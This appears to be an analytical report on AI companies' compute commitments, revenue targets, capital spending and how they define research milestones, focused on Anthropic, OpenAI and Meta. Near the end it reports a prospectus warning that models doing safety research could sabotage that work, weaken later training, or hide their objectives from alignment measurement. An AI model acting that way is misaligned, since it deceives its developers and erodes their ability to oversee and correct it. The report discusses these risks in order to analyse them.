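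So far, Anthropic's customers have stayed and spent much more. *Net revenue retention* compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, and Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo. This is strong evidence that customers found the product useful over the past year, but weaker evidence about the next one, because a business that raised its spending ninefold under a pay-as-you-go contract can lower it just as quickly. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, so a good deal of Anthropic's revenue depends on the decisions of a few hundred managers.

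A smaller item in the filing is more directly related to safety. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy. That is around $2 billion, some of which it would presumably lose if it enforced the policy perfectly.

Anthropic expects its growth rate to fall, even though its commitments depend on rapid growth. How much growth do the obligations need? Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It had grown 144% in the second quarter and grew 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors project the next four quarters on two assumptions:

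- If growth stays at 47% a quarter, Anthropic takes in $193.6 billion.
- If the growth rate keeps shrinking as steeply as it just did, Anthropic takes in $81.7 billion, and revenue then levels off at around $84 billion a year.

In the first case, Anthropic can easily pay the year's $70.7 billion. Its costs other than compute were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a non-cash charge. If they stay at that level, or about $23 billion a year, the company ends the first year $12 billion short in the second case. Its obligations then average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which widens the gap to about $56 billion a year and brings the total shortfall to a little under $200 billion.

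Anthropic has the money for this because its listing went very well. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion before the banks took up their option on additional shares. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders who sold. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price. With the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October, Anthropic would have about $250 billion before fees.

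Anthropic could probably pay its computing bills until the end of 2030 even if growth nearly stopped in 2027, but it would enter 2031 with most of its cash gone and nearly $450 billion of obligations left. If revenue instead fell by half at once and stayed there, the cash would last until about the middle of 2029. Both estimates leave out interest, price cuts and any further orders.

Anthropic would need to bring in about $175 billion a year after September 2027 to cover its obligations from revenue alone, assuming that other costs stay at a third of revenue. That is about two and a half times its third-quarter pace. Few companies of this size have grown so quickly, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year.

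A three-month delay to a model wouldn't stop Anthropic from paying its suppliers in 2027, and probably wouldn't in 2028 either. If Anthropic's managers feel pressed to release on time, the pressure is more likely to come from competitors, or from shareholders who paid $83 because they expect growth, than from the company's commitments to suppliers.

Some of Anthropic's funding depends more directly on revenue. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A revenue forecast written into such a condition is also a target, because Anthropic could lose the money if it misses it. The Broadcom notes help with chip rent at first but cost more later, because the 9% interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. A sum borrowed this way grows by more than half in five years.

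### What it cost Anthropic to order too little

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its sales were much higher. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term commitments. Anthropic wrote that such compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long contracts. Without the donation charge the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the expensive compute didn't cause the loss by itself. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's cash flow from operations at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of the year, so the company wasn't running out of money.

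Anthropic didn't name the seller. For the same quarter, SpaceX reported $5.03 billion in revenue from an unnamed Customer B, and a news report at the end of October identified the customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the two amounts nearly match, though neither company's filing confirms the connection.

The filing doesn't give the price difference, so this is a rough estimate. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. At the second-quarter ratio, third-quarter revenue would have needed $8.2 billion of compute instead of the $9.9 billion it spent. If high prices account for all of the extra $1.7 billion, the short-term compute would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic paid about 50% more because it bought late.

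The true premium could be higher or lower. Anthropic says its underlying efficiency was improving, which would have hidden some of the premium. But some of the new capacity may have gone to research, which brings in no immediate revenue and would lower the ratio regardless of what the capacity cost.

In the newsvendor model, a developer that can buy more at the last minute doesn't lose a sale when it orders too little. It only pays the price difference. If a unit costs 1 in advance and 1.5 at the last minute, then a missing unit costs 0.5 and an unused one costs 1, and the best order is

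F(Q) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

In the model, the developer's best strategy is to order enough compute to meet demand in only a third of cases and buy any more it needs late. Ordering above the median forecast would be best only if late compute cost more than twice as much as compute ordered early.

By this formula, caution is worth an expensive quarter like Anthropic's. But the formula holds only if late capacity is always for sale and no customers leave while waiting for it. Any customers who left over the usage limits in the spring add to the cost of ordering too little.

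### Why Anthropic ordered so much

Present demand explains the short-term purchases well, and Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper capacity as it becomes available. Present demand is a weaker explanation for contracts that start between 2028 and 2031 and for payments due in the 2040s, because both depend on a forecast.

It is harder to tell what kind of forecast a lease reflects, because managers who extrapolated from past revenue could have signed the same lease as managers who expected AI to automate most office work. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason. It says its ability to pay depends on customer growth, and it tells investors that its business depends on using AI to speed up AI research.

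The split between research and serving customers can't settle this, because Anthropic chooses it after buying the compute. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, $9.7 billion for future models and $2.4 billion for serving current ones, also somewhat overstate research's share. Together they exceed the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all compute in that half-year, going by Sacra's nine-month total, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the $8.9 billion leaves about $6.5 billion, so research and other uses still took over 70% of the compute.

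The delayed chip orders are somewhat better evidence, and they count against the idea that a capability forecast determined their size. A company sure of its 2029 models' capabilities and earnings would have less reason to wait until its needs were "more certain".

Anthropic most likely placed its near-term orders because customers were waiting, and its long-term orders because it expected better models to bring in more customers. Orders that grew while sales were disappointing would be stronger evidence that capability forecasts were driving investment, and OpenAI's orders come closer to fitting that pattern.

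### OpenAI's compute figures

OpenAI's public estimates of its computing needs changed a great deal in nine months.

| Date | Amount | Period | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | About eight years | "Commitments", in the words of chief executive Sam Altman |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | A compute target, given to investors |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure, in a presentation for a computing deal |

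The last two rows come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI presented the February figure as scaling back its plans. But the $1.4 trillion figure covered a longer period, so the two could both have been true if OpenAI meant to do most of its spending after 2030. The July figure is 43% above the February one. Stan warns that part of this increase may come from a difference in definitions, because infrastructure can include things that compute doesn't.

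Each figure also suited its audience. In February OpenAI was talking to investors who had reason to worry about overspending. In July it was preparing a computing deal, and a company about to build data centres for OpenAI would welcome a forecast of high demand. Both figures could still be honest, but when a range of estimates is reasonable, a company can choose the one that suits its audience.

By this report's definitions, these are mostly targets, because a company can't drop hundreds of billions of dollars of real obligations in four months without paying penalties or renegotiating with many suppliers at once. OpenAI certainly has binding contracts too, but until it files its own prospectus, outsiders can't tell them apart from its plans, as they now can for Anthropic.

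In the same July materials, OpenAI forecast revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. If growth were steady, revenue would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion cost of compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI would therefore need outside money even if every forecast came true. It expected to use up $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. The cash figure could fall while the compute figure rose because, as Stan explains, OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

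Current sales don't explain well why OpenAI raised its five-year estimate by 43%. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion. At that rate, revenue would nearly double in a year, which is somewhat faster than the 77% growth in the plan but hardly enough to justify so large an increase in the estimate. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI that quarter. The increase might instead reflect a bolder view of what OpenAI's future models could do, a wider definition, higher prices for computing, or fear of running short of it as Anthropic had. The published figures don't favour any one of these explanations.

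### Missed targets and the Brockman memo

OpenAI's revenue then rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $10 billion, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts. Dina reports that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that it was still about $50 billion two months later, nearly 20% below the company's target. That implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

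If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, its revenue for 2026 will be about $35 billion, narrowly missing the $36 billion in the July presentation. But the annualised figure is the better guide to 2027. With no further growth, revenue that year would be $50 billion, while steady progress towards OpenAI's 2030 forecast would require about $64 billion.

OpenAI has much less room for such a shortfall than Anthropic, and is more likely to be left unable to pay for its computing if its models arrive late. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue by its own adjusted measure, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue. Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap. Constantin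 adds that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors.

On 3 December 2026, the day news of the shortfall came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue". He asked them to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". This was partly because OpenAI planned to list on the stock market in 2027, after which outsiders would examine its results more closely.

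*Discounting* means valuing money less the later it arrives. At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a month, a dollar due in a year counts as 56 cents and a dollar due in two years as 31 cents. If OpenAI expected a new model to bring in $1 billion, a two-month delay would lower the discounted value of that revenue by about $93 million, even if customers eventually paid the same amount.

A manager could set that amount against the benefit of two more months of safety testing. But the benefit of testing, unlike the lost revenue, usually isn't quantified, so the comparison may favour release even when nobody intends it to. The memo is about choosing projects, and OpenAI can leave its release gates out of the calculation. The memo also exempts some long-term work, including drug development, and Brockman promised continued investment in the most advanced reasoning models. It is therefore good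 evidence that revenue targets influence what OpenAI's staff work on, but only suggestive evidence that they influence when that work is released.

Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". That is sensible for a software team, which can drop a project when its forecast turns out wrong. In its July presentation, however, OpenAI planned $856 billion of computing through the end of 2030.

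## What the large technology companies tell their shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies that were already very large before ChatGPT. Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon and Microsoft build data centres to use themselves and to rent out. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has built mostly for itself. Every three months, executives at these companies publish results and answer stock analysts' questions on an *earnings call*. They usually also give *guidance*, a forecast of their company's revenue or spending. Guidance on capital expenditure is an unusual forecast because the executives who give it also decide most of the spending. Once investors have heard it, it works much like a target.

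### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, puts spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expects it to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Amazon plans to spend $200 billion in 2026, about a quarter of that year's total.

Companies often say that spending will rise long before they give a figure. In October 2025, Meta (2025) expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion that year, and told investors only that the dollar increase would be "notably larger" in 2026. A year later, its guidance for 2026 was $135 billion to $145 billion, an increase of $63 billion to $75 billion. Meta (2026) had raised the bottom of the range from $125 billion to $130 billion in July, and the company raised it to $135 billion in October.

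For 2027, the companies have again given investors few figures. *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More* (Bleeker, 2026) reports that Alphabet said in April 2026 that its capital expenditure would rise "significantly". Meta was still drawing up its 2027 budget in October and gave no range, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Otto's $1.2 trillion is therefore an outside estimate of spending that some of the companies haven't finished planning.

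The guidance for 2026 is more precise, but Alphabet and Meta would both have to speed up their spending sharply to meet it. The Alphabet figures below come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). *Free cash flow* is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
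| Free cash flow, third quarter | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Fourth-quarter spending needed to meet the 2026 plan | $63 billion to $73 billion | $49 billion to $59 billion |
| Increase on the third quarter that this requires | 23% to 42% | 41% to 70% |

If Meta spends no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its spending for the year will be about $14 billion below the bottom of the guidance range it raised in October. Its managers presumably know what deliveries are due, so spending may well rise enough to reach the range. If it doesn't, the most likely reason would be late chips or unfinished buildings rather than a change in the managers' view of AI.

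These companies used to build out of their large profits, but they increasingly rely on outside money. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, according to Rijo. The total is more than four times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet was probably raising money for later spending too. Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. It bought back no stock in the second quarter, after buying more than $10 billion a year earlier, and its finance chief, Susan Li, spoke of moving towards "a greater mix of debt", Fortune (2026) reported. Meta isn't short of money, since it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, but its lenders now also have a financial stake in the forecast.

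Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). As with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, the total doesn't show how much the company could still cancel.

### Orders, shortages and expectations

Executives give three reasons for spending this much: customers have already signed for the capacity, customers want more than the company can supply today, or future AI will be capable enough to make the capacity valuable. A signed order is the strongest reason because the customer has taken on part of the risk. A current shortage is a good reason to build for next year but a weaker one to build for 2030.

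Microsoft has relied heavily on signed orders to explain its spending to shareholders. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in January 2026 that customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the chips it was buying. Amazon has put more emphasis on a shortage of capacity. When it announced its $200 billion plan in February 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it.

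Alphabet can show its shareholders growing sales at Google Cloud, which rents out computing. The business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes this to demand from businesses for AI infrastructure and services. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, so the growth didn't come from selling at a loss.

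Even so, Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was two-thirds larger than its cloud revenue. Some of the equipment serves Google's own products. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was increasing the number of searches and that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. Alphabet is betting the rest on cloud sales continuing to grow quickly. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports the doubled revenue and the negative cash flow in the same headline, and both result from building ahead of demand.

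The rival explanation, that developers and their suppliers build because customers are waiting, fits these three companies fairly well in the near term. But Meta has had few outside customers for its computing, and it still spent 54% of its third-quarter revenue on capital, compared with 40% at Alphabet.

### Meta's case for building early

On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave the clearest capability-based argument for spending. He said some people expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) within a few years, while others expect it to take five years, seven years or longer. He thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases.

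Zuckerberg argued that Meta would lose a great deal if superintelligence came early and the company wasn't ready, but would lose little if it came late. He didn't claim that it would probably come early. If it came late, Meta's advertising and recommendation systems could use much of the computing, and Meta could also sell computing to other companies or sell access to its models. In the worst case, it would slow construction for a while and grow into what it had built, at the cost of "some loss and depreciation".

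This makes Meta like a newsvendor who can reuse unsold stock and so should place a large order on almost any forecast.

If the advertising business can profitably use whatever computing the researchers don't need, Meta should build about the same amount even if nobody at the company expects superintelligence soon. The forecast affects how much Meta builds only to the extent that the fallbacks are worse than Zuckerberg suggested.

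Li's answers on the same call suggest that the forecast did have some effect. She told analysts that Meta's planned 2026 spending was growing in all areas, but that the AI needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced models, were growing the most. She didn't say how the spending was divided. The division also makes models for Meta's existing products, so its share of the budget would overstate how much of the spending depends on superintelligence.

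There is decent evidence that more computing helps the advertising business, which is one of the fallbacks. Li described a new system for choosing ads that used more computing and data than earlier ones. In testing, it raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram by more than 2%. Such a test compares the new system with the old one over the same period, so the gain can't be due to a strong economy. But a gain of this size from one new system doesn't show that advertising could make good use of tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment meant for something else.

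Meta's company-wide figures are harder to interpret. Revenue grew 26% in the third quarters of both 2025 and 2026, while quarterly capital expenditure rose 80%. Meta may have needed a lot of new computing to keep growing at that rate from a larger base, and some of the equipment is probably not in use yet. It might also have grown nearly as fast with less.

Zuckerberg said that Meta's advertising business was running in a "compute-starved state", and that the company kept building computing capacity based on what seemed an aggressive assumption about its needs, then finding that it wanted more. The demand he described came mostly from Meta's own teams. They may have good uses for the computing, and both he and Li said that those uses would be profitable, but internal requests are weaker evidence of value than Google Cloud's sales to paying customers.

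Selling computing to outsiders was only an idea for Meta in October 2025, when Zuckerberg said that companies asked about it almost every week. By July 2026 he was talking about "potentially selling compute directly" to businesses, according to Constellation Research's *Meta feels the AI squeeze in Q2* (2026). UC Today's *Meta Q2 Results* quotes an analyst who saw a $10 billion deal to rent computing to Anthropic as a sign that Meta could rent out capacity for more than it had paid. In October, Moadel (2026) wrote in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* that Meta had no outside renters to share the cost. Both accounts could be right if the Anthropic deal hadn't yet brought in any money.

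$10 billion is about 7% of what Meta plans to spend in 2026. If slower AI progress delayed superintelligence, Anthropic would probably want less computing power too.

Slowing construction looks affordable, at least after a moderate mistake. Suppose Meta buys $50 billion of equipment too early, and the equipment lasts five years but sits idle for two. Meta would lose about $20 billion of the equipment's value, which is roughly one quarter's profit. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 was $22.9 billion, excluding a large legal settlement. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy doesn't apply to a company in this position.

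But Meta can slow down only the spending it hasn't committed to. In October 2025 Li said that Meta was preparing data centre sites so that it could add capacity quickly later. A year later, Moadel reports, a company filing showed future spending commitments well above the July level, largely for computing and data centre leases. Meta will have less room to slow its spending if it carries out more of its expansion through such contracts.

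### How the reasons changed

As Meta's spending grew, Zuckerberg's public reasons for it shifted from future AI towards benefits to the current business. In the April results, he said that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026). In July, his prepared statement began with AI's benefits to the existing business. In October, after free cash flow had turned negative, he told investors that "our investments are paying off, the core business is strong".

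One prepared quotation per quarter is weak evidence, and Zuckerberg may have had better results to talk about. Still, Meta raised its spending guidance in both July and October while his emphasis changed, which suggests that the stated reason is a poor guide to what determines the amount. A chief executive picks the argument that shareholders are most likely to accept. Meta doesn't publish its internal forecast, and nobody can observe what it would have spent if Zuckerberg had expected superintelligence in 2040.

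Investors' reactions are also inconclusive. Gerut reports that Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day of the October results, and Moadel reports that they were down 3% the next morning. Moadel attributes the fall to the spending outlook, but the outlook had hardly changed, and a judge had just ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case.

Analysts can also use these calls to try to turn a forecast into a target. In October 2025, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether investors should expect an updated frontier model (one of the most capable available) in the following year. Zuckerberg replied that he had no specific timing to announce. A date given to shareholders is hard to take back, so this was a sensible answer for anyone who wanted to leave room for testing.

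He was less guarded a year later about Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which more than 10 million people had set up in its first six weeks. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that he planned to make it ten times as efficient in its use of computing within a year, and expected it to become highly profitable within several years. The efficiency goal has a deadline, and analysts can ask about it every quarter. A team under pressure could meet it by finding better methods, or by giving each request less computing and accepting some loss of quality.

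### Backlogs that depend on OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's *backlog* consists of signed orders it has yet to deliver. Those orders are a strong reason to build only if the customer can pay. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or around $280 billion. That is more than five years of OpenAI's revenue at its current annualised rate of about $50 billion.

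Oracle, which also rents out computing, depends on OpenAI even more. Its backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter in mid-2025. OpenAI has described its agreement with Oracle as worth more than $300 billion over five years, so that agreement probably accounts for most of the increase.

Google has a similar tie to Anthropic, which has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. That is about as much as Google Cloud would earn from all its customers in a year at the third-quarter rate.

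OpenAI expects its revenue to multiply by 2030 and signs contracts for the computing it would need. Microsoft and Oracle add these contracts to their backlogs, which they show to shareholders as evidence of demand, and order chips to fulfil them. Many of the chips come from Nvidia, whose own orders then rise, so it books factory capacity from its suppliers. All three companies are partly relying on OpenAI's plan, though an investor who looks at them might think each has independently found strong demand.

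The plan also needs outside money even if every forecast comes true, so part of what Microsoft and Oracle count as signed orders depends on investors continuing to believe in models that OpenAI hasn't built. This makes Hood's reason for spending more similar to Zuckerberg's than it sounds.

A backlog is also slow to reflect bad news. When OpenAI missed its revenue target in late 2026, the prices in its contracts stayed the same. A supplier normally reduces its backlog when it changes a contract or no longer expects the customer to pay, which could be long after the customer's results start to fall short of its forecast.

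Suppliers have some protection. Customers other than OpenAI made up 55% of Microsoft's backlog in January. If OpenAI fell behind because Anthropic was winning its customers, Anthropic might rent the spare capacity. General disappointment with AI would be much worse, particularly for Google, which could lose Anthropic's orders and have to cover some of its lenders' losses.

Suppliers therefore have a reason to care about when developers release new models, although Microsoft and Oracle could mostly wait out a delay of a few months. Google can also put pressure on Anthropic by attaching revenue targets to its funding.

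## Published roadmaps, contract terms and hiring plans

In October 2025, OpenAI published its goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That same week, Mark Zuckerberg declined to tell analysts when Meta's next frontier model would arrive. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built the intern. Outsiders can therefore compare its published goal with what it later counted as success, which is rarely possible with AI developers.

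### What OpenAI promised

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced both goals and plans for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity on a livestream. It wasn't entirely clear whether the goals were forecasts or targets. Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a written summary, he called the dates internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information described the announcement as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki.

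Altman also called the dates the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, which made them closer to targets than to forecasts. Nobody at OpenAI gave a probability, so an investor couldn't tell whether "plausible" meant a 30% or an 80% chance.

Altman also connected capability to spending more directly than executives usually do. He wrote that OpenAI was comfortable with its $1.4 trillion of commitments because of "what we see on the horizon for model capability growth and revenue growth". Building faster would require more confidence in future models and revenue. His statement is good evidence that a capability forecast was one of OpenAI's reasons for ordering so much computing, though he didn't say how much of the order depended on it.

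The intern itself would need only a small part of the capacity ordered. Altman expected it to run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most AI computing. If it needed 300,000 of them, each drawing 2 kilowatts including cooling, it would use 0.6 gigawatts, or 2% of the planned capacity. OpenAI must have wanted the rest for customers, training, and perhaps the more capable researcher due in 2028.

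### How the definition changed

In October 2025, OpenAI's Pachocki had a near-term aim of building an AI intern that could handle end-to-end work packages and reliably propose follow-on experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. By March 2026, the goal was an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days, according to Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". These tasks had to include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

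The few-days standard was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it to fit the result. Other parts of the definition became easier to meet. The intern went from being "autonomous" in March to working "under human direction" in September. The tasks became "well-defined", and the intern no longer had to propose follow-on experiments. That is arguably the hardest part of the October description, because nobody has specified in advance what a good proposal looks like.

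The September definition also requires only that the system can do some tasks that take a few days. A system that finished anywhere from one in ten to nine in ten of such tasks would arguably meet it.

Small changes like these can effectively move a deadline by many months. Suppose the length of task that AI can reliably finish doubles every four months. If AI can do one-day tasks in September 2026, it would be able to do four-day tasks in May 2027. A company that can choose between those two standards after the fact could be eight months late by the harder one and still announce that it finished on time.

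### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI said it had met the goal "according to our measurements" and published many of them. Most measure how much its researchers use *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with limited help.

By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. In January, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. People don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time, so the increase is some evidence that the agents were useful. But the researchers don't pay for the processing, and their employer was trying to build this product.

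OpenAI also reported that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours an agent spends on a failed approach count the same as hours spent finding a serious bug.

The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing supply grew too, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

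The success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the level of success hard to interpret. If 500 of 1,000 sessions succeeded, 200 failed and 300 were unclear, the reported rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%.

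The trend could still be right if the share of unclear sessions stayed about the same. But researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the measured gain understates the real one if they gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks of a few days are several times longer, and OpenAI found that more complex tasks need more steering. This need for help is compatible with "under human direction", and human interns also ask questions, but it is harder to reconcile with the autonomous intern described in March.

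Some of the more persuasive evidence is anecdotal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and the questions apparently didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Nobody was trying to make these numbers look good, an advantage over a measure that a company picks to show progress.

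### Whether OpenAI could have missed

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded it. This is a fair criticism because nothing outside the company would have forced OpenAI to announce a failure, although Altman had prepared people for one.

OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses in its case. It published the intervention rates and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity. It had also paused some training on its latest models weeks before the deadline, so it wasn't pursuing the date regardless of the consequences. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki published his own post that weekend, urging AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

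OpenAI probably built something that many researchers would accept as an intern, but the announcement is much weaker evidence that it built what Pachocki described in October 2025.

OpenAI could have set a stricter milestone by reserving 100 research tasks in 2025, each taking a skilled person two to four days, and asking outside researchers to judge the results a year later. The pass mark might have been 50 accepted results, with no more than one intervention each. But the tasks could have become outdated by the deadline, and confidential research is hard to show to outsiders.

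A milestone that a company can clearly miss also creates more schedule pressure. If OpenAI's managers could declare success with whatever they had in September, they had little reason to skip a safety test to meet the deadline. The announcement is hard to trust because it is vague, but that vagueness may have made the deadline safer.

The description of the 2028 system may be changing in a similar way. In October 2025, The Decoder reported a plan for a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing one that "can work under human supervision". A supervised system is probably easier to build, and it is also safer if the supervision is real. OpenAI added that it wouldn't necessarily pursue rapid *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. The decision would depend on whether humans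 could keep control.

### Anthropic's dates and its plan to automate research

Anthropic has published dates for very capable AI as predictions rather than goals. Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei gave a less aggressive forecast to the Council on Foreign Relations that month, putting the probability at 70 or 80 percent for a period ending in 2029. For someone deciding when to open a data centre, the two extra years matter much more than the difference between 70 and 80 percent.

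At the Council event, Amodei also made an easier prediction to check, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of new code at the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic adopts its own tools earlier than almost anyone, so the prediction was right about the direction but too early for the software industry as a whole.

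Favaro and Clark added that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. The increase in code does not necessarily make research eight times faster, since a researcher can easily produce eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas.

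The business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop", depends on automating much more of this work. A company that expects to lose to its rivals without that automation has to treat it as a requirement with a deadline.

Anthropic describes the automation as a danger in the same filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its statement that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It adds that some of its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure alignment. A release gate could then become less reliable even if nobody was in a hurry, because the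 models helping to build the tests might have the faults the tests are meant to find.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which triggers extra safety rules. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, Rijo reports. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met it. METR, an outside evaluator, had measured some acceleration by then, but Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

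So a capability forecast can trigger a safety rule as well as a purchase. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has reached this milestone, as OpenAI did with the intern, but its incentives are more mixed. Declaring the threshold met brings extra obligations, which is a reason to wait, but it is also evidence to prospective shareholders that the business plan is working.

### Contracts that depend on milestones

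A loosely worded goal does little harm on a livestream, but it matters more in a contract, where one side may gain from declaring that a capability has arrived while the other loses. The two sides therefore need to agree on who decides whether it has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI had to rewrite their terms on this several times.
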